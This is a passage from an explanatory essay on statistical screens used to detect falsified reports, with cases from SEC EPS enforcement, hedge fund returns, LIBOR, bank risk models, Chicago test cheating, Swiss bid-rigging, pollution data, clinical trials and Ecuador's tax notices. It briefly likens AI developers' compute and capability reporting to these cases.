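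The scores predict alleged violations and restatements, but only slightly. The SEC later alleged a violation that began within five years at about 1.4% of companies with at least one four in their last ten profitable quarters and 1.6% of companies with none. For *restatements*, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, the rates are about 15.9% and 16.4%. These rates are calculated from the regression coefficients in the appendix. With hundreds of thousands of observations, even differences this small are statistically significant. An investigator who looked into every company without fours would find a violation or restatement only slightly more often than one who chose companies at random.

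Dell is the study's most striking example. According to AlixPartners' *Four Is the Loneliest Number*, Dell reported no fours from when it went public in 1988 until 2006. It restated several years of results in 2007, and in 2010 it settled SEC charges that it had used hidden reserves to reach its quarterly targets. An honest company would have roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance of going 70 quarters without a four. However, the newspaper article that made Dell's missing fours famous appeared in 2010, after the restatement, so the case does not show that the screen would have led anyone to Dell in advance.

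### The SEC's earnings-per-share cases

BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (2018) reported that SEC enforcement staff had asked at least 10 companies about accounting adjustments that might have raised their earnings per share (EPS). AlixPartners, citing a newspaper's sources, adds that SEC economists had reproduced parts of the study. The inquiries became the EPS Initiative, which uses data analysis to find companies worth investigating. It led to at least five settlements with companies between 2020 and 2023.

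| Company and year of settlement | Period | Main finding | Company's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface, 2020 | 2015–2016 | Unsupported adjustments, often when internal forecasts fell short of analysts' estimates | $5 million |
| Fulton Financial, 2020 | 2016–2017 | An allowance that conflicted with the company's stated method; its reversal later added a cent to EPS | $1.5 million |
| Healthcare Services Group, 2021 | 2014–2015 | Late recording of the cost of legal settlements | $6 million |
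| Rollins, 2022 | 2016–2018 | Cuts to reserves just large enough to round EPS up in two quarters | $8 million |
| Gentex, 2023 | 2015–2018 | Undocumented changes to bonus accruals, one of which kept EPS in line with estimates | $4 million |

The first two cases in the table come from the SEC (2020), the third from the SEC (2021), the fourth from the SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022) and the last from Cooley's *SEC Enforcement's "EPS Initiative" Chalks Up Another One* (2023).

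The investigation of Gentex, which makes car mirrors and other parts, established a motive that a screen of digits could not have revealed. In October 2015, the company's chief accounting officer set aside $300,000 for executive bonuses, then cut the sum to $100,000 the next day. In an email quoted by Cooley, he told the finance chief that he "had to reduce in order to keep .27 per share".

The first four companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's announcements do not include the number of companies it flagged and then cleared, so the five settlements are weak evidence of the screen's precision. The announcements also do not include the rule the SEC used to flag companies, which may have involved more than a search for missing fours. AlixPartners noticed that Interface and Fulton had met or slightly beaten analysts' estimates for several quarters in a row before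 a sharp fall in EPS, and suggested that the SEC also monitors such runs.

### A gap below zero in hedge fund returns

Hedge funds often own assets that aren't traded daily, so their managers have some freedom in valuing them. In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, Bollen and Pool (2009) combined the monthly returns of many funds and found far more small gains than small losses, which is bunching at a threshold of zero. They suspected that managers were reporting small losses as small gains.

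Two other patterns supported their interpretation. The jump was absent in the three months before an audit, when a manager might be more careful. It also disappeared when they measured returns over two months at a time, as one would expect if a correction followed an inflated month.

Jorion and Schwarz, in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, offered a simpler explanation for the excess of returns just above zero. Most funds charge a performance fee on gains but not on losses, and the databases record returns after fees. With a fee of 20%, a gain of 1% becomes 0.8%, while a loss of 1% is unchanged. The same number of gains now falls into a range 0.8 times as wide, so the concentration of returns just above zero rises by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. In McCrary's test, that alone gives θ = ln 1.25, or about 0.22, even if every report is accurate.

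Jorion and Schwarz tested in two ways whether performance fees caused the jump. Funds with no performance fee showed no jump until the researchers subtracted a hypothetical fee from their returns. When the researchers added fees back to the returns of funds that trade mainly in shares, the jump disappeared. A smaller jump remained in funds with less easily traded assets. Jorion and Schwarz attributed it largely to the properties of those assets, such as bond yields that did not fall below zero. Non-equity mutual funds, whose prices managers cannot manipulate, also had a large jump.

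*Discontinuities in Returns* (Chan, 2021) used a breakdown of returns that Australian pension funds give their regulator and that the hedge fund databases lack. The data cover 12,412 quarterly results from 2013 to 2018 and separate income, such as dividends, from changes in the value of the assets. The distribution of total returns jumped at zero, but the distribution of changes in value, the part a manager could inflate, was a smooth bell curve.

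The jump came from income. Funds whose assets had lost value tended to receive more income relative to their size, mostly from dividends, and this lifted many of them from a small loss to a small gain. Managers could not have arranged it, since the companies that issue the shares set the dividends and independent custodians hold the cash. Chan then found the same jump in the returns of American listed shares, which come straight from market prices, so McCrary's test had flagged data that could not have been misreported.

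The hedge funds may still have cheated. The pension funds held most of their money in assets with market prices, so their managers had less opportunity to cheat. Chan's account can explain why the jump fades over longer periods, because income becomes small compared with changes in value, but it is less clear why a mechanical effect would disappear just before an audit. Still, Chan reports that Bollen and Pool had estimated more than 20,000 cases of manipulation in one database, while the SEC examined only 321 hedge fund managers in 2006. If fees and dividends caused most of the jump, a regulator working through those cases would have spent years investigating honest funds.

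A screen aimed at a single fund avoids some of these problems but needs a long record of returns. *A screen for fraudulent return smoothing in the hedge fund industry*, an earlier paper by Bollen and Pool, considers a manager who reports gains at once but spreads losses over later months. Each month's reported return is then partly predictable from the previous month's, especially after losses. In their simulations, the screen had limited ability to detect this pattern because most funds have short records.

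### Fraud scores and the cost of false alarms

Accounting researchers have also combined many ratios into a single score. Beneish's *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999) introduced the M-score, which uses eight measures, including sales growth, accruals and whether customers' unpaid bills are growing faster than sales. *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) proposed the F-score, which divides a company's estimated probability of misstatement by the average for all companies. If the average were 0.5%, a company with a score of 2 would have an estimated probability of 1%, so it would still almost certainly be innocent.

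Adding more measures does not always help. When Malenko and colleagues put the components of the M-score and F-score into one regression, the M-score's accruals measure no longer predicted SEC enforcement, probably because the F-score has its own accruals measure. Missing entries also reduced the sample from 122,019 company-years in their simplest regression to 40,151 in the one with the most measures.

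Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach*, trained an algorithm on raw items from company accounts instead of ratios and reported better predictions than earlier models. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning in the Detection of Accounting Fraud*, disputed the improvement. When a fraud lasts several years, an algorithm trained on the early years and tested on the later ones can succeed by recognising the company. The original study had a safeguard against this, but Walker argued that the labelling of some cases defeated it. Bao, Ke and colleagues later published a correction.

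In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst (2022) examined whether any of seven fraud prediction models would save more than it cost. Even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for every fraud it caught, so its precision was below 1%. For such a model to save money, catching one fraud must be worth more than 100 times the cost of a false alarm.

Whether a model was worth using depended on who used it. All seven cost too much for auditors. Investors could gain from the M-score and, at strict cut-offs, from the F-score, perhaps because they can avoid a flagged company's shares. Several models were worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations and whose mistaken inquiries reduce a company's market value relatively little. That loss would not stay small if a regulator published its flags.

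All these scores depend on confirmed cases, and there are now fewer new ones. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* (2025) counted 20 SEC actions over financial reporting and audits by early December 2025, compared with a yearly average of 79. In the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, the SEC began only five actions of any kind against public companies and their subsidiaries, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency refocuses on fraud* (2026). *‘Back to Basics’ Enforcement* (2026) attributes the decline to factors including staffing, a government shutdown and stricter approval rules, and does not suggest that companies have become more honest.

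Skadden's *SEC Announces Dedicated Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit* (2026) reports that the SEC has created a specialist accounting unit, so the number may recover. But a model trained on data from these years would treat some companies as honest even though the SEC would once have pursued them.

### LIBOR: a panel of banks that could shade together

Most of the screens so far relied on thousands of filers, but the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was based on reports from a handful of large banks. Each working day, these banks stated the interest rate at which they believed they could borrow from other banks, whether or not they had borrowed anything at that rate. A trade association turned the answers into a benchmark for loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

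Banks had two reasons to misreport their borrowing rates. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a high rate suggested that other banks considered the reporting bank unsafe. A bank that held contracts tied to LIBOR could also profit from a small rise or fall in LIBOR, depending on the contracts.

To guard against outliers, the association discarded the highest and lowest answers before averaging the rest. The dollar panel had 16 banks for much of this period, so the association dropped the top four and bottom four and averaged the other eight. Suppose the honest answers run from 3.00% to 3.30% in steps of 0.02 percentage points. The middle eight then run from 3.08% to 3.22% and average 3.15%. If the bank at 3.30% answers 3.00% instead, its answer is still discarded, but the other banks each move up one place in the order. The middle eight then run from 3.06% to 3.20% and average 3.13%.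 On contracts worth $10 billion, that difference is worth $2 million a year.

The bank gains nothing by answering 3.00% instead of 3.06%, which would also bring the average down to 3.13% and would look less odd. A bank that wants to move the rate therefore has a reason to aim for the edge of the middle group, so dishonest answers may bunch there.

Comparing each bank with the panel works badly when several banks shade. Let cᵢ be bank i's true borrowing cost and sᵢ the amount it subtracts. Its distance from the panel's average is then

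(cᵢ − c̄) − (sᵢ − s̄)

where c̄ and s̄ are the averages of the true costs and of the amounts subtracted. As in any comparison with peers, shading that all the banks share cancels out. The result is worse if weak banks shade more than strong ones. Suppose true costs average 3.20% and the banks subtract 0.10 points on average. A weak bank with a true cost of 3.60% subtracts 0.50 and answers 3.10%, exactly the panel's average. An honest bank with a true cost of 3.20% looks 0.10 points too high. A screen of the panel would clear the worst offender and might flag the honest bank.

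Banks' reports of their borrowing costs can be checked against a measure that the banks do not report themselves. One possible measure is the price of a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a bank fails to repay its debts. If insuring a bank's debt becomes more expensive, lenders presumably consider the bank riskier and should charge it more. In May 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* used these prices to argue that several banks were understating their borrowing costs.

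In *LIBOR Manipulation?*, Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues (2012) tested the allegation that banks had manipulated LIBOR. They compared LIBOR with other short-term interest rates, and the banks' individual answers with swap prices and stock market values. They found some odd answers but concluded that the evidence did not fit effective manipulation of the overall rate.

Snider and Youle (2010) were more suspicious in *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?*. The banks' answers were only weakly related to swap prices, and some banks claimed to borrow more cheaply than rivals whose debt was cheaper to insure. Answers also clustered around the edge of the middle group, as the averaging rule should encourage. This clustering matters because swap prices are an imperfect guide to borrowing costs. The most common swaps cover five years, while LIBOR loans lasted a year at most, and short-term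 and five-year risk can diverge in a crisis. An honest answer may therefore differ from what swap prices suggest, but that would not by itself explain why answers clustered where they had the most influence.

In June 2012, Barclays admitted that it had submitted false rates, some to help its traders and others to make the bank look healthier, and agreed to pay roughly $450 million to American and British authorities. The central evidence was emails and messages between traders and the staff who submitted the rates. Other banks settled later. The cautious conclusion that Abrantes-Metz and colleagues reached about the overall rate was therefore a poor reason to believe that individual banks were honest.

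Even with the messages, it was hard to say which answers were false. If a bank could reasonably estimate its cost at anywhere from 3.05% to 3.10%, choosing 3.05% because it suits the traders is not obviously a lie. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes, a former LIBOR trader, and Carlo Palombo, who had traded on its euro counterpart. The trial judges had in effect told jurors that an answer influenced by trading interests could not be genuine, but the court ruled that this was for the juries to decide. An AI developer that makes two lawful estimates of its training compute and files the lower one raises much the same problem.

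### Bank risk models: several answers to the same question

The international Basel standards let many large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. A bank with riskier loans must fund itself with more capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains by making its loans look safe. Comparing banks' average estimates is nearly worthless for detecting this, because few banks use these models and their businesses differ. A bank with a low average may simply have safe customers.

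In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Plosser and Santos removed the effect of differences between borrowers by comparing several banks' estimates for the same borrower. Large American companies often borrow from several banks at once through a *syndicated loan*, and each bank estimates the probability that the company will default. If three banks put that probability at 2.0%, 2.2% and 1.2%, the third bank cannot defend its lower estimate by saying that it has safer customers.

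One low estimate still proves little, since the third bank may know the company better. But the banks share many borrowers, and honest disagreements should largely cancel out across them. Suppose honest estimates for a single borrower differ with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. If the disagreements are independent, their average over 100 borrowers has a standard error of 0.8/√100, or 0.08 points. A bank whose estimates are 0.3 points too low on average would be almost four standard errors below its peers. A small number of filers can thus provide a large sample if they answer many of the same questions.

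Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates of risk for the same borrowers. The pattern also held within individual banks as their capital changed, so a permanently optimistic model cannot be the whole explanation. They also compared the estimates with the interest rates on the loans, since a bank has good reason to charge a risky borrower more, whatever it tells the regulator. Poorly capitalised banks' estimates were worse at explaining these rates, which suggests that the estimates left out risks the lenders had taken into account.

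This comparison, like one within the LIBOR panel, misses shading that all the banks share. A regulator can detect shared shading by waiting and checking the reports against actual outcomes.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) compared banks' trading results with a risk figure the banks report, called *value-at-risk*. A bank that reports a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at the 99% level is predicting that it will lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Researchers can test this prediction against the bank's own daily results, without comparing it to other banks.

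A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate bank's losses should exceed its figure on two or three of them. The Basel rules traditionally allow up to four such days before capital requirements rise. If the days are independent, the chance of five or more is 11% for an accurate bank and 87% for a bank that sets its figure too low and has losses above it on 3% of days. Those false alarm and detection rates are respectable for a screen that uses one year of data from one filer.

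Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk more often in the following quarter. The effect was larger for banks with big trading operations and in periods of severe financial stress. Banks may have underreported their risk, but a crisis could produce the same pattern without underreporting, because it can both reduce a bank's capital and cause losses that a model based on calmer times doesn't predict. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a step in the Basel rules that changes how much a bank gains by underreporting, and found that underreporting responded to it.

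Neither study used confirmed cases of lying. A bank short of capital might choose a more optimistic model that the rules permit, and its staff might even believe in it. The results identify the banks and periods for which a regulator should trust the reported risk least, but an investigator would still need a particular bank's internal records to show that it knew its figure was wrong.

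## How well do screens work where the truth could be checked?

Measuring the same thing again, both for filers that a screen flagged and for filers that it passed, is a better test of the screen than past enforcement actions. The Chicago public schools did this in 2002 with a screen for teachers who altered their pupils' answers.

### Altered answers in Chicago

Every spring, Chicago pupils took a multiple-choice exam called the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. From 1996, the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also began to hold back low-scoring pupils in some grades. Staff could easily cheat, because they "cleaned" the answer sheets before sending them off, rubbing out stray marks and darkening faint ones.

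In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt built their screen from each pupil's answer to each question, for grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000. The data cover more than 40,000 classes, counting each year separately.

Their first indicator is an unusual jump in scores followed by an unusual slump. A teacher who corrects answers raises this year's scores but teaches the pupils nothing, so the gain should vanish the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its pupils' average gain in each year and calculated

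SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

If a class ranks at 0.98 this year and the same pupils rank at 0.04 next year, its score is 0.98² + (1 − 0.04)², or 1.88. A talented teacher's class might also rank at 0.98, but if the pupils then make ordinary progress and rank at 0.50, the score is only 1.21.

The second indicator is a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's other test scores and background. They looked for the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions, and measured how closely the pupils' answers matched across the whole test. They also checked whether the matches were concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right. They ranked the classes on each of these four measures and added the squared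 ranks.

Either indicator can have an innocent cause. A weak class may get a gifted teacher for one year, and pupils who have studied the same topics may give similar answers. But the two indicators were only slightly related in most classes, while the share with large score swings rose steeply among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed this rise to cheating, and estimated that cheating occurred in 4–5% of classes each year.

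### The 2002 retest

Arne Duncan, the head of the Chicago schools, read this research and invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a retest, which *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes. Three to four weeks after the original exam, specially trained staff from the central office gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets closely. The choice of classes depended on that year's gains and answer patterns because the next year's scores did not exist yet.

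The table shows the average gain from 2001 to the original 2002 exam and the change from that exam to the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

| Group | Classes | Reading gain | Reading change on retest | Maths gain | Maths change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
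| Anonymous tip-offs | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | Not retested | Not retested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Reading scores in the most suspicious classes fell by more than a year's progress within a month. Some pupils may have tried less hard because the retest did not count towards anything, but this would have lowered scores in the other groups too.

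In maths, classes with suspicious answer patterns had gained 30.0 points and classes with ordinary ones 28.8, so a screen based on gains alone could hardly have separated them. On the retest, the suspicious classes lost about three times as much as the ordinary ones. Chicago had recently been choosing classes for retests by their gains, which would have sent inspectors to some of its best teachers.

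Some flagged classes probably had large but real gains, as Jacob and Levitt suspected. In maths, the most suspicious group still had an average gain of 19.3 points after the retest, compared with 16.9 for the whole city on the original exam. The screen's precision depends on how large a fall in scores counts as proof of cheating. Almost all of the 70 or so classes flagged for their answers lost a substantial number of points, but only 29, about 40%, lost more than a full grade's progress on average. School officials investigated those 29, looking at erasures and visiting the schools, and later began disciplinary action against some staff.

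The retest is much less useful for measuring the detection rate. If 5% of classes cheated, a random group of 24 would contain about one cheating class, which is too few to show how many cheats the screen missed. To estimate the detection rate, Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets on a computer and ran their original screen on them. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the screen caught the change 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60% of cases, or 34% if they scattered the corrections across the test. Only extreme cheating, such as six corrected answers for every pupil, was very likely to be flagged.

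Honest scores vary a lot from year to year, so a teacher can moderately inflate the scores of a class that would have done badly without making the class look unusual. But when the researchers simulated good teaching that helped half the class answer six more questions correctly, the screen wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time.

Jacob and Levitt also used the retest to compare their four measures of suspicious answers, which they had weighted equally. The best predictor of a fall in scores was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Blocks of identical answers were a rather poor predictor, although they look the most incriminating, and matches concentrated in a few questions predicted almost nothing. The school district could not have discovered this without a second measurement.

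### Rigged bids for Swiss roads

When a public authority invites bids to build a road, a cartel can agree in advance which of its members will win. The other members submit *cover bids*, which are deliberately too high but make the bidding look competitive. A cover bid is therefore a false report of the price a firm would accept.

In a made-up example, five builders bidding honestly offer 1.00, 1.04, 1.09, 1.15 and 1.22 million Swiss francs. In a rigged tender, the chosen winner bids 1.20 million and the others bid 1.235, 1.24, 1.245 and 1.25 million. The *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 8% for the honest bids and 1.6% for the rigged ones. The rigged winning bid is also 35,000 francs below the next bid, while the losing bids are only 5,000 francs apart. Researchers have found similarly isolated winning bids in Japan.

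In *Screening for Bid-rigging* (2017), Imhof, Karagök and Rutz looked for these patterns in 282 road-building tenders from one Swiss canton between 2004 and 2010. Imhof and Karagök worked for the secretariat of the Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO), which wanted to rely less on whistle-blowers. The three researchers had no prior information about collusion in these tenders, only official records of 1,491 bids from 138 firms.

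At first, the results were ambiguous. A cartel that rigs only some contracts can be missed in a canton-wide average. The researchers therefore combined the two screens to pick out suspicious contracts and firms, and tested whether those firms seemed to take turns winning. They found a group of firms that behaved like a local cartel. COMCO opened an investigation in 2013 and sanctioned eight firms in 2016.

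The investigators found evidence that does not depend on the statistics. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020) report in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* that the firms, from the See-Gaster region, met once or twice a month. Before each meeting, one firm sent round a table of future contracts, and each firm put one star beside those it wanted and two beside those it wanted badly. Losers generally bid at least 2–3% more than the chosen winner, which is the kind of gap the screen was designed to detect. COMCO proved that the cartel had tried to rig at least 200 contracts worth 67.5 million francs. Two firms applied for leniency and two settled, but four appealed.

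The screen led COMCO to six of the eight firms. It missed one because that firm did not bid for the canton's contracts, and another because that firm was small and had taken part in too few suspicious tenders.

### Error rates of the later versions

Wallimann and colleagues later tested the original screen on bids from See-Gaster and from a second cartel in the canton of Graubünden. By then, COMCO had established which tenders the cartels had rigged. When outsiders bid against the cartel, the screen detected only 8–14% of the rigged tenders.

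One bid from outside the cartel can hide the pattern. If an honest builder bids 1.05 million francs in the invented rigged tender, the coefficient of variation rises from 1.6% to 6.4%, close to the honest tender's 8%. Wallimann and colleagues therefore calculated their statistics for every possible group of three or four bids within a tender. With six bids there are 20 groups of three, and ten of them exclude the honest bid. They then used known cases to train a machine-learning program to recognize which combinations of statistics indicated a cartel.

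The researchers measured the share of all tenders, rigged or honest, that each method classified correctly. When every bidder belonged to the cartel, machine-learning methods were right 81–83% of the time. When outsiders also bid, the new method was right 67–84% of the time, depending on the sample, compared with 61–77% for an earlier machine-learning method. Accuracy fell as the share of outside bids rose, probably in part because the cartels bid more competitively against outsiders.

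Because most tenders are honest, an accuracy of 80% can still mean that most flags are wrong. If a cartel rigged 10% of tenders, and a screen flagged 80% of the rigged tenders and 20% of the honest ones, only 31% of the flagged tenders would be rigged.

The original screen exposed a real cartel even though it recognised so few rigged tenders, because investigators do not need to recognise every one. If a cartel rigs 200 contracts and a screen flags 10% of them, the same few firms will appear repeatedly among the 20 flagged contracts. A firm that had rigged one contract would probably have escaped, as the small firm in See-Gaster at first did.

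The later error rates are also based partly on cartels that are easy to recognise. See-Gaster is in the data because an earlier screen found it, so a program trained on that cartel may learn to detect similar ones. A cartel that bids differently might not be labelled as one in the data, because nobody has caught it.

Wallimann and Sticher (2023), in *On suspicious tracks*, applied such programs to bids where nobody knew whether the bidders had colluded. They trained the programs on data from three convicted Swiss cartels, where the programs classified about 80% of tenders correctly, and then screened 1,818 tenders from the Swiss Federal Railways. The programs flagged 2.6% to 10.9% of these tenders (roughly 47 to 198), depending on the method and the estimated probability of collusion required for a flag.

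Nobody can calculate the precision of these flags without investigating them. The programs' accuracy on past cartels may not carry over to railway tenders. If most railway tenders were honest and the programs wrongly flagged 20% of honest ones, they would have produced about 360 flags, far more than they did. Wallimann and Sticher argue that railway construction resembles the road-building markets in their training data, but they warn against using programs trained in other countries, where different procurement rules may change how cartels bid.

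### Pollution reports and outside measurements

Factories and power stations often measure or estimate their own pollution, but they cannot control the readings of instruments outside their sites. *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) used satellite data to check the reports of Chinese coal plants. Monitors in the plants' chimneys recorded the concentration of sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages the lungs and causes acid rain.

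Reported concentrations fell after stricter limits took effect in 2014. Satellite readings confirmed a fall in regions with the milder limits, but did not show a matching fall in regions with the toughest limits, where plants had the strongest reason to understate their pollution.

Chimney monitors can show a larger fall in pollution than satellites do even when no plant has misreported, because the two instruments measure different things. A chimney monitor records the concentration in one plant's exhaust, while a satellite records the gas in the air over a wide area, including gas from nearby factories and homes. If power stations produced 40% of the gas over a city and halved their emissions, the satellite reading would fall by only 20%, and growth in emissions from other sources could cancel that out. The comparison can direct inspectors to a region, but they would still have to find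 out which plant, if any, had tampered with its monitor.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, similarly checked the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American industrial plants report how much of each listed chemical they release, against readings from the US Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors. Some of the large falls that companies reported were not matched by falls of similar size in the monitor readings.

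They also applied Benford's law to the first digits of the reports and found a poor fit for lead and nitric acid. But the inventory lets plants estimate their releases, so rounding or a standard formula could explain the poor fit. The air monitors are stronger evidence because a plant's estimation method cannot affect their readings. Even so, a monitor some distance away may miss a real reduction if the wind or a neighbouring plant changes what reaches it.

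### Patient records and summary tables

A medical journal usually receives only a summary of a trial, such as the average age and blood pressure in each group of patients. In *False Individual Patient Data and Zombie Randomised Controlled Trials Submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of *Anaesthesia*, examined trials submitted to the journal. He had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for some trials and only the summary for the rest. He reported false data in a far larger share of the trials with spreadsheets than of those with only summaries.

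A summary table can hide fabricated data. If a researcher recruited 20 patients with an average age of 54 and a standard deviation of 11.0 years, then copied all their rows to make 40, the average would still be 54 and the standard deviation would fall only to 10.9. Nobody could detect the copying from the table, but an editor with the spreadsheet could sort the rows and find 20 pairs of patients with exactly the same age, weight and blood pressure.

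Access to the spreadsheets probably does not explain the whole difference. The journal did not choose at random which authors had to supply them, and some requests followed doubts about a trial, so the trials with spreadsheets may have contained more fabrication than the others. Carlisle's verdicts also rest mainly on his own reading of the data. He could not repeat the measurements, as the Chicago schools could, or search an office for the plan, as COMCO could. His comparison is good evidence that detailed data reveal more suspicious patterns, but weaker evidence of how many of the suspected trials were fraudulent.

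### Conditions that helped the screens

These screens, like the comparison of banks that shared borrowers, had many observations of each filer. A Chicago class of 25 pupils taking a 40-question test produces 1,000 answers, so a class can look suspicious even if no single pupil does. The Swiss firms bid in many of the same tenders, and a chimney monitor takes readings all year.

The detail of the data mattered as well as the quantity. If Chicago had kept only each class's average score, Jacob and Levitt could not have distinguished good teachers from cheats. Detailed records are also harder to falsify, because the invented entries have to agree with one another. A teacher can easily raise a class's average, but it takes more care to give every pupil a believable mix of right and wrong answers at the same time.

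A second measurement outside the filer's control can bring a suspicion closer to proof, but it costs money. Chicago could afford to retest no more than 120 classes, while Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 cheated each year. The screen helped the district choose which classes to retest. A regulator that repeated a developer's capability tests on an AI model would be making a similar check.

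The second measurement can be imperfect, as long as its errors are unrelated to the filer's reasons for lying. Clouds can spoil a satellite reading, but they are no more common over the power stations with the strictest limits. By contrast, a retest run by the teachers under suspicion could have repeated the original falsehood.

### The screens nobody writes about

Successful screens are more likely to become known than unsuccessful ones. A competition authority that fines a cartel has a reason to publicise the method that found it. If the investigators find nothing, they may never mention the screen, and the honest firms they examined are unlikely to disclose that they were investigated.

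Publishing only successes can make even a useless screen look good. Suppose 20 authorities each use a worthless screen to choose one market to investigate, and one market in ten contains a cartel. On average, two of the authorities will find a cartel. If only those two publish, readers will see two successes and no failures.

Some published studies report failures. Imhof and colleagues cite a study of two international price-fixing cartels, one in lysine, an animal feed additive, and one in citric acid. Prices varied less than usual during the lysine cartel, but not clearly so during the citric acid cartel. They also describe the few documented attempts to find unknown cartels with complex economic models as not very encouraging. Wallimann and colleagues report that a test of whether firms' bids are statistically independent failed to identify many pairs of colluding firms in the canton of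 Ticino. Every road builder there had belonged to a cartel that rigged all public tenders for more than five years and raised prices by about 30%.

Another weakness of studies of convicted cartels is that researchers know which tenders were rigged before they choose a statistic. With dozens of statistics to choose from, one will probably separate the rigged tenders from the honest ones by luck. Wallimann and colleagues reduced this danger by randomly dividing the tenders into a training set and a test set. But tenders from the same cartel ended up in both sets, so the test does not show how the program would perform on a cartel that was not in its training data.

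The Chicago retest is less open to these objections. Before the second exam, Jacob and Levitt predicted which classes would lose points, and they published the results for both the classes they expected to be honest and those they suspected. But school officials chose which classes on the researchers' list to retest, limited the number at any one school after principals complained, and in a few cases gave up when principals or parents refused. If schools with something to hide were more likely to refuse, the retest missed some of the classes that would have lost the most points.

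## How have filers changed their reports once they knew the screen?

The teachers in Chicago and the road builders in See-Gaster probably did not expect anyone to screen their answers or bids. A filer who does expect screening can avoid a flag by starting to tell the truth, but there are also other ways to avoid one.

In a hypothetical example, a tax office announces that it will flag any restaurant that reports sales below the card payments its bank recorded. One restaurant took $400,000 by card and $200,000 in cash last year and had planned to report $350,000. The owner could now report the full $600,000. She could also report $600,000 but invent cleaning bills to lower her taxable profit, which moves the falsehood to an item the office doesn't screen. She could leave out the cash and report exactly $400,000, which just passes the screen. Or, if the rule applied only to restaurants with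 more than 50 seats, she could lawfully avoid it by removing tables until she had 50 seats or fewer.

Each of these choices removes the flag, so a tax office that sees fewer flags after its announcement doesn't know whether it has led restaurants to report honestly, lie more convincingly or keep their business smaller.

### Telling the truth

Ecuador's tax authority did something similar in 2011 and 2012. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that the authority sent to companies in those years about their tax returns for 2008 to 2010. The authority had estimated each company's revenue from other records, such as its customers' declared purchases, its card sales and its exports. If the estimate was higher than the revenue on the company's return, the authority emailed the company and asked for a corrected return. Because the tax years were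 already over, companies could change only what they reported, not what they had sold.

Most of them did nothing. Depending on the year, between 11% and 19% filed a corrected return. Some emails never arrived, and the authority could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand.

The companies that responded raised their reported revenue by more when the notice stated the authority's estimate, so their corrections may not have reflected their true revenue. The notices about 2009 and 2010 included the estimate. Companies that raised their revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and 36% of those that filed a correction matched the estimate exactly. When the notices about 2008 left the estimate out, companies added only 36 cents per dollar, and 6% of corrections matched it.

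The exact matches are a reason for doubt because the authority's records omitted most cash sales to the public. Its estimate was therefore a minimum, and a truthful company would usually have had to report more. The contrast between the two kinds of notice suggests that companies admitted about as much as they thought the authority could prove.

Better records and firmer enforcement may produce more honesty. Carrillo and colleagues mention that most Americans report their wages accurately. Their employers report the same wages to the tax office, and employees know that the office will almost certainly act on a mismatch.

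### Moving the falsehood to another item

The companies in Ecuador also reported 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue. Company tax falls on profit, so the new costs cancelled out almost all of the new revenue. Each dollar of discrepancy raised taxable profit by only (1 − 0.96) × 0.93, or about 3.7 cents. The notices brought in about $2 million in tax. The companies that filed corrections would have owed about $23 million more if they had matched the authority's revenue estimates and left their costs alone.

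Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that companies often made the honest mistake of forgetting a whole branch of their business, including both its sales and its costs. Of the companies that received notices, 28% had originally reported no revenue, which is hard to do by accident. More profitable companies should also tend to have more profitable forgotten branches, but the profit rate on the added amounts was unrelated to the rate on the original return. The item that companies raised most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which an official can hardly verify without a full audit.

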